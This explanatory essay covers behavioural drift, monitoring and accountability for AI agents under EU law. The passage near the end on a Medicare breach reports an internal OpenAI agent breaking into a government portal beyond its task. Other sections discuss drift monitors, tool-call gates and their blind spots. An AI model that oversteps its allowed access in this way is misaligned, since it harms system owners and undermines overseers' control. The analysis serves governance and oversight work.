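Suppose the manufacturer tested its procurement agent in January and approved it. By June, the agent has stored six months of notes on vendors, and the developer of its language model has released an update. The January approval is useful only if the agent still behaves much as it did in the tests. If the manufacturer approves 200 agents one by one, it also assumes that agents that follow the rules individually will also follow them as a group.

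### When a change makes a new system

Behavioural drift is a change in how an agent acts after its assessment, caused by memory, new tools, new prompts or an updated model. The AI Act does not use this term, but Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" of a system already on the market. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets those requirements. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, and a customer who makes such a modification takes on the provider's duties.

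*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that uses a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Using the tool for promotions, feeding it attendance data and adding video analysis would together probably be a substantial modification. Retraining it on recent applications is a less clear case, as is a switch by the vendor to a newer language model. Much depends on which changes the provider foresaw in the initial assessment, so a provider can avoid some later reassessments by describing expected changes broadly at the start. In June, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

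Drift through memory doesn't fit the definition well because nobody makes the change at a particular moment. Nannini and colleagues trace the concept to EU product law, whose software guidance was written for separate updates and patches. They consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

### The argument that drifting agents cannot comply

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market. Their argument has four premises.

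One concern is that an agent's behaviour can drift beyond what the provider assessed, for instance because it combines its tools in unexpected ways. The best reply is that limits outside the model don't drift with it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a gate on the agent's tool calls keeps every run within a contract, whatever calls the agent requests. Drift therefore can't make the agent exceed a spending limit that such a gate enforces. It can still change which job applicants an agent prefers, and no gate can check those preferences from a single tool call.

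A provider can tell drift from ordinary random variation without versioned, replayable records of the agent's tools, memory and rules, so the next premise, that such records are necessary, is too strong. For example, the provider can run the same thousand test cases every month and compare the failure rates. However, this detects only changes that affect results on those cases, and it may not reveal their cause.

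Nannini and colleagues then argue that a provider that can't detect drift can't meet the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale. Article 43(4) of the Act does allow a system that keeps learning to change within limits that the provider assessed and documented in advance. But the provider still has to know whether the agent has left those limits, so only providers that can measure drift can rely on this allowance.

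The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest, so these requirements are not "already binding", as the last premise claims. The argument is therefore about what providers will face then.

With that correction, the conclusion holds for a provider that neither records its agent's state nor measures its behaviour, but not for every agent that changes. Nannini and colleagues propose that the provider take regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, continuously compare its behaviour with the behaviour that was assessed, and reassess the agent when a threshold is reached. Taking snapshots is ordinary engineering, but the comparison is harder because validated methods for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems do not yet exist.

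### What a hash of the agent's definition detects

The simplest way to check whether an agent has changed is to hash its definition (its prompt, tool list, settings and model name). If the hash differs from the one on the approval form, a gate can block the agent from starting. *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (2026) uses hashes to detect when an agent's policy or evaluation no longer matches the recorded version.

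| Change | Does the hash of the definition change? |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the prompt | Yes |
| Someone adds a payment tool | Yes |
| A tool behaves differently under the same name and description | No |
| The agent writes a note that vendor C delivers late | No |
| The supplier database gets new prices | No |
| The model's developer updates it under the same name | No |

If every start passes the gate, it therefore enforces that no agent runs with an unapproved prompt or tool list, but not that the agent behaves as it did when approved.

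Adding the memory to the hash doesn't solve this, because the hash would then change after nearly every task. It could still identify a snapshot, but it would be useless as a warning. A company that runs its own copy of the model can hash the weights. A company that rents a closed model depends on the developer to keep old versions available and announce updates, unless the developer offers cryptographic proof of which model answered.

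### Measuring drift statistically

Statistical drift detection compares what the agent does now with what it did during a reference period. Suppose that in January, 50% of the agent's tool calls were searches, 40% were emails and 10% were draft orders. In June, the shares were 30%, 40% and 30%. A common measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of shares with the average of the two. It is 0 for identical shares and 1 for sets with nothing in common. In this example it is about 0.06. The company has to choose the value that triggers an alarm.

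Such a measure can give early warning. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) of Santander AI Lab compared it in a simulation with a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. The divergence measure raised an alarm a median of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for the other monitor. But the researchers built the simulation so that the mix of harmless actions always shifted first.

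The measure can also miss harmful drift. If the procurement agent starts favouring expensive vendors but makes the same mix of searches, emails and orders, the divergence stays at zero. But a busy season could trigger an alarm even though the agent is working properly.

### The Drift Bounds Theorem

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, Bhardwaj (2026) tries to limit how far an agent's behaviour drifts. Each contract lists conditions for starting, conditions that must hold throughout, limits on actions such as spending, and ways to recover from violations. The agent breaches the contract if it breaks any hard rule, but it may break a soft rule if it recovers within a set number of steps. A drift score D, from 0 to 1, combines the share of rules broken with the change in the agent's mix of actions.

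The theorem assumes that the score changes over time according to the equation

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts without correction, γ is the strength of the correction, and σ dW is random noise. The correction, γD, grows with the drift score D and balances α when D = α/γ. In the long run, the score fluctuates around this value with a variance of σ²/(2γ). If α is 0.02 and γ is 0.1, the average is 0.2, and doubling γ halves it.

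This is standard mathematics, but it applies to a real agent only if the agent's drift follows the equation with constant α, γ and σ. A model update could suddenly change all three. The paper's condition for bounded drift, γ > α, is also weaker than it looks, because it keeps the average score below 1, which is already the highest possible score.

Bhardwaj tested the prediction on four models in simulated financial advice sessions of 12 turns, with another language model judging compliance. GPT-5.2's drift score stayed near 0.08 for eight turns, then rose to 0.17 by the twelfth. The other models also drifted more in the second half, and the highest reported score was 0.264. Bhardwaj takes these results as confirmation, but a score still rising at the end of a session doesn't show where it will level off. The fitted curves explained 49% to 75% of the variation. Sessions without a contract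 had no drift score, so the test can't show that contracts reduced drift.

In a related test of seven models, agents under contract complied with 88% to 100% of the hard rules, and the system logged the remaining violations without correcting them. Compliance was therefore an estimated property, although the paper calls its method runtime enforcement. Bhardwaj works at Accenture and had a patent pending on the method, a claim since withdrawn. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) treats the framework as an initial step that still lacks a quantitative theorem on how well contracts withstand drift.

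### How many test runs a claim needs

A company can also measure the failure rate directly once it has defined failure. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) defines it by describing a class of acceptable outcomes rather than one correct sequence of steps. These outcomes can include referring the case to a person.

Suppose the manufacturer wants to rule out, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails on more than 1 in 1,000 purchases. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n runs without a failure would be 0.999^n. The manufacturer needs this chance to be at most 5%:

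0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

It therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 runs. The manufacturer can't start again after every failure until it gets 3,000 clean runs in a row, because even an agent with too high a failure rate would eventually pass.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real purchases, and that the agent stays the same. After a material change, the count restarts at zero because the earlier runs tested a different agent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) likewise state in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that a reliability certificate does not carry over to an upgraded model, a different mix of tasks or a new arrangement of agents.

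At ten minutes per run, 3,000 runs take 500 hours of agent time, which is manageable if many run in parallel. Waiting for 3,000 real purchases would take the manufacturer six years at 500 a year, and the model would almost certainly change before then.

### When compliant parts make a non-compliant whole

Suppose the manufacturer has one agent draft orders and a second agent check them. If each missed 10% of errors independently, both would miss only 1%. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether agents fail independently, using 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents ran the same model, Mistral Small 24B, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one did. With that much overlap, two agents that each miss 10% of errors would both miss about 9.5%. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing that model from a different vendor did not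 reduce it significantly further.

A change to one system can also affect another that nobody has changed. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's vendor releases a planned update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but the ward system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may miss patients who are getting worse.

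De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated how discrimination can arise in this way. In their simulation, 200 automated components decide on loans for two groups who are equally creditworthy. One group has thin credit files, so the components are less certain about its members. Each component subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

For example, two applicants might both have an estimate of 0.5, with λ set to 0.3. The first has an uncertainty of 0.30 and scores 0.41. The second has little credit history, so an uncertainty of 0.65, and scores about 0.31. If the threshold is 0.35, only the first gets a loan. Every component still passes its own control, which checks whether applicants with the same score get the same decision.

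In the simulation, the components raised λ in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, although no component violated its own controls. These results come from a stylised model and are not an estimate of what happens in banks.

The case is also less collective than the paper's title suggests, because comparing approval rates by group within one component could have revealed the problem. That comparison fails when small gaps add up. Suppose four agents screen each application in turn, and each passes 90% of one group and 85% of the other. Every agent stays within a 5-point limit on the gap between groups. But if their decisions are independent, 66% of the first group and 52% of the second pass all four, a gap of more than 13 points that does not appear in any single agent's figures.

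### Shared records within and between organisations

Within one bank, the agents can report to a shared record that a gate checks before each decision. The record can show that approval rates for different groups are diverging across the whole chain, or that one agent has read confidential prices and passed them to another that is allowed to send email. In the simulation, a monitor reduced the authority of some components and corrected the rest whenever the approval gap exceeded 5 points. This held the gap at 5.2 points. But the monitor had direct access to the true gap. A real bank may not know which group an applicant belongs to, and it would learn of the gap only after a delay.

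A shared record also can't enforce every collective rule. A gate can keep total spending under a limit by refusing the next order. But refusing the next loan may widen an approval gap, and narrowing the gap may require approving people the agents rejected. The record can still be used to estimate the gap and alert the bank, which can then pause automatic decisions and look for the cause.

No equivalent exists between organisations. Suppose twenty manufacturers use agents built on the same model, and a quirk in the model makes all the agents rank vendor C last. Each manufacturer is free to choose another supplier, and each log contains a single ordinary rejection, but vendor C loses most of its market. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) argues that contracts for individual agents become structurally insufficient in some groups of people and agents.

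Detecting the pattern would require combining the twenty logs, but competitors have commercial and often legal reasons not to share quotes and supplier choices. The model's developer may process all twenty comparisons without knowing that they concern the same vendor or which orders followed. A secure enclave could count the rejections without revealing each company's data, but the companies would first have to join, record their decisions in the same format and agree on how many rejections are too many. Even then, the count could only raise an alarm, because no single gate controls purchases at all twenty companies.

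## Accountability: deciding who answers for an agent's actions

If twenty manufacturers' agents all reject vendor C, each manufacturer can answer for its own rejection, but nobody answers for the twenty rejections together. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. The forum may be a court, regulator, parliament or company board. The actor has to be a person or an organisation, because an AI agent can write an explanation but has no money, job or licence to lose.

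People often confuse accountability with causation, blame and liability. Suppose the procurement agent orders 400 valves of the wrong diameter because a sub-agent misread a data sheet. The cause is the misreading. Moral blame may belong to an engineer who knew that the sub-agent misread tables and released it anyway, or to nobody. Legal liability determines who pays, and the manufacturer probably owes vendor B the price because its own agent placed the order. Accountability means that the head of purchasing has to explain the order to the board, which can withdraw the agent or dismiss someone.

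### Liability without a log

Nian and colleagues claim that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". This nearly follows from their definition of accountability, which covers only what an auditor can find out and includes no forum or sanction. The claim is less obvious under Bovens's definition, and strict liability is a good test of it.

Under strict liability, a party pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The injured person has to prove the harm, what caused it and, in product liability cases, a defect, but doesn't have to reconstruct every step the agent took.

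Even a claim based on fault may need very little evidence. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, which contradicted the airline's policy. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, as Blycha and colleagues note. The airline had to pay him about C$800. He had a screenshot of the chat, and nobody needed the chatbot's prompts or logs.

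So a court can impose compensation without an audit trail. But paying compensation doesn't establish what went wrong or how to prevent it. The manufacturer also needs the trail once it has paid vendor B and wants its money back from the software company. The fault may lie in the manufacturer's own instructions, the software company's sub-agent or the language model, and without a log the manufacturer can't show which. Strict liability spares the injured party from having to trace the fault and leaves that to the companies that built and ran the agent, which seems sensible because they decide what it records.

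Holding someone accountable still requires one technical fact, the identity of the agent's owner. If an anonymous agent sends vendor B a fraudulent order, the vendor can prove its loss and the cause but has nobody to sue. An identifiable owner therefore matters more for compensation than a complete record does.

Blycha and colleagues call strict liability for deployers an open legal question. They warn that the risk could deter companies from using agents if the companies can't practically manage or insure it. They argue for a legal registry of their own design, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Insurers routinely price accidents that nobody can trace step by step, but they rely on long claims histories, which agents don't have yet.

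### How well a program can find the culprit

Disputes between the companies would be much cheaper to settle if a program could identify from the log which step went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced this task, which they call automated failure attribution, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts looked for the decisive error in each run, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

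The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the same errors by reading each log all at once, reading it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half more likely to contain the mistake. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the step was right in 14.2%. Random guesses would have averaged about 21% and 12%, so the model was barely better than chance at finding the step.

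Newer models do much better. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 drew a graph of which steps reused earlier results, then worked backwards from the failure, checking each link against the log. The team works at Amazon Web Services, which sells tools for inspecting agents' logs. The table compares the paper's results with the earlier ones on the same data, when the model isn't given the correct answer to the original task. The short runs have at most 10 steps, and the long ones have up to 130.

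| Method | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o reads the whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 reads the whole log | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 builds and searches a graph | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

On the short runs, most of the improvement in finding the step came from the newer model, and the graph added 9 points. On the long runs, even the best method found the exact step less than a third of the time. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports similar limits on a different set of 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. Its best result was 23.6% for the exact step and 36.2% for a guess within five steps.

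Fuller records help identify which step caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. This raised the share of correctly identified steps from 17% to 30%, and rerunning the system to test the suspected steps raised it to 33%. They estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Zhang and colleagues' dataset can't be reliably attributed from the agents' outputs alone.

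Some higher scores call for caution. *DeFA* (2026) names the right step in 80.3% of 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), each failure in that benchmark comes from injecting an error into a successful run. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that such errors can be easy to spot for the wrong reason. A simple classifier that looks at each step's reasoning in isolation finds 95% to 100% of them in two of the benchmark's systems. *DeFA* scores 17.2% on the longest runs in the original dataset, where the failures are real.

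Many real failures also have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs of customer service agents, most of which had stopped before finishing the task. They replayed the runs and could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 (11%).

Even with a perfect record of what happened, which agent is responsible for a failure can depend on how responsibility is defined. Suppose the sub-agent misreads the valve's diameter at step 8, and a second agent, whose job is to check the order against the plant's specification, passes it at step 20. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the failure lies at step 8, because correcting that step would have saved the order. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to the checker, because the error was still recoverable until the checker missed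 it. The facts are the same under both definitions, so choosing between them requires a judgment about what each agent owed the others.

Automated attribution can still help engineers, who can often identify the agent that fails most by adding up verdicts over many runs, even when single verdicts are unreliable. But it would be weak evidence for making a particular company pay. Courts will also seldom need to know which of the manufacturer's own agents failed, since the manufacturer answers for all of them, but the question matters when the agents belong to different companies.

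### The responsibility gap

A perfect trace could still end at a step that no person chose. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines will cause harm for which nobody can justly be responsible. His argument has four premises:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
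3. The machine can't bear responsibility itself.
4. Nobody else is in a better position than the maker and the operator.

It follows that nobody is responsible for some of the harm. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up such machines, so he expected this gap in responsibility to persist.

The second premise fits today's agents fairly well because their actions depend on memory and on text from strangers, even though their models' weights usually stay fixed in use. The manufacturer still controls a great deal. It chooses the agent's tools, sets its spending limit and decides whether to use an agent at all.

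The first premise is the weakest. It is plausible for moral blame, but the law often requires less. Blycha and colleagues point out that negligence law requires a company to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. Since other companies' agents have publicly exceeded their instructions, a deployer can hardly claim that this was unforeseeable. The law can also assign responsibility by role, even when the person who pays is not at fault. For example, an employer pays for the damage when an employee drives a delivery van carelessly, although it neither predicted nor controlled the driving.

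Assigning responsibility by role settles who is liable when an agent harms someone, but the person harmed may also want someone to blame, and perhaps nobody did anything wrong. Legal systems already handle many accidents of this kind.

Someone has to assign the roles in advance, though, and this is harder when many agents produce an outcome together. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe joint outcomes that no component or owner can explain or answer for. They cite a proof that checking a collective decision procedure for responsibility gaps is Π₃-complete, which means it is believed to be harder than even the hardest problems in NP. A company can't count on finding every gap by analysis, but it can name one person to answer for the joint outcome, whichever part caused it.

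### Blame on the nearest person

Naming someone as responsible for an agent's actions is unfair if that person has little control over them. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) warned of this in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its maker. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a confusing situation and little time to respond.

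A later case partly fits the warning. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She could have braked, and federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works.

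The manager who approves valve orders is in a similar position. With 30 seconds per request and hundreds of requests a day, the manager will miss some bad orders, and the log will show the manager's name next to "approved". A more detailed audit record can make this worse if it identifies the approver but leaves out the conditions of the approval. The manufacturer should also record what was on the screen, how long the manager had and how many requests came before. A board or a court could then see whether the manager had a real chance to stop the order and, if not, hold the person who set the workload accountable.

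### How the law allocates responsibility now

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software. Member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers only products placed on the market after that date, so agents already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software.

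The directive eases the problem of missing evidence. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Blycha and colleagues note that a product's ability to keep learning after its sale is a factor in whether it is defective. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose later through an update under its control.

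But the directive protects only natural persons. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, except where the property or data is used for professional purposes. A consumer whose home assistant agent deletes her family photos may have a claim. The manufacturer with 400 useless valves has no claim under the directive, and neither does a consumer whose agent books the wrong flight. They have to rely on contracts and national law. The European Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

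The AI Act instead imposes duties on providers and deployers, and authorities can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching most of these duties. The Act does not entitle anyone to compensation. The main high-risk duties do not apply yet, so regulators have little to enforce under this part of the Act.

In the United States, courts apply older law to AI agents. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal court allowed a job applicant to argue that Workday, which sells AI screening software, had acted as the employers' legal agent. The ruling means a provider can't assume that only its customers will answer for discrimination, though the court did not find Workday liable.

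A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go further and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The draft had not become law as of 4 December. It addresses Matthias's problem directly, because a developer could no longer defend itself by saying it never intended the action. It would also shift liability towards the company that knows most about the model, though that company may know nothing about a particular valve order.

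### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Its task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament in November.

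| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from one health agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency notice the email | 84 |
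| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

According to OpenAI's email, the model had discovered that the server would run commands sent through the portal's public interface without requiring a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information.

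Technical controls could have prevented the breach itself. A list of permitted websites might not have been enough, because it could have included the statistics portal, an obvious place to research medical spending. A tool that returned only stored copies of public pages would have worked, since the agent could not have sent the server anything, but it would also have blocked legitimate queries on the portal. Another option was to pause the run after the failed attempt at the first agency. A simple program can do this when a server returns "access denied", but recognising subtler attempts takes a fallible classifier. Services Australia could also have fixed the flaw, which any attacker might have found.

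The 54-day delay before OpenAI documented the breach was a failure of detection. It found the breach by reviewing past runs, so some usable record existed, but OpenAI had not examined that record in time. Automatic scanning could probably have shortened the delay, though it would not be guaranteed to catch every such case.

OpenAI did not report the breach for the next 29 days, even though it had the evidence and knew whose system its agent had entered, so a better log would not have helped. It then emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for about a day and a half. The government did not inform the prime minister's office and its own AI Safety Institute until nine days after the email. A legal deadline and an agreed contact would have helped more than any mechanism inside the agent. Article 73 of the AI Act would not have covered this breach,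 but it sets such a deadline for providers of high-risk systems, who must report most serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that disclosure had taken "way too long" and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The documents became public because a senator, Fatima Payman, requested them, so parliament was the forum that obtained an account of the government's own delays.

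OpenAI may have to answer to a court over other incidents. On 16 November, California sued the company after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models and agents, including one in July that affected the AI company Hugging Face. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses OpenAI of testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about safety. A court can compel OpenAI to produce evidence and can order remedies, which a prime minister's complaint can't do.

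### What a named owner is worth

Technology can supply evidence and the name of an owner. The manufacturer's gate can enforce a rule that every agent using its systems has a named owner on record, by refusing credentials to any agent without one. But Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can establish that someone technically authorised an agent, not who is legally responsible for it or whether that authority was valid.

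The name also has to identify someone who can pay. If the software company sells its agent through a subsidiary with €1,000 in the bank, vendor B may be unable to recover its loss even with a complete log and a valid signature. Legislators could require insurance, as they do for cars, or a deposit. A program could lock the deposit and release it on a signed order, but a court or an arbitrator would still have to decide whether the agent caused the loss and how large the loss was.

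A sanction also has to affect someone who can change how the agent works. Deleting the procurement agent has no effect on the software company if it can start an identical copy a minute later. A fine, a lost contract or a ban on selling the agent gives the company's managers a reason to fix the agent. Before the first order, the manufacturer can specify in its contract who investigates a complaint, how quickly the software company must hand over its logs, and who pays in the meantime.
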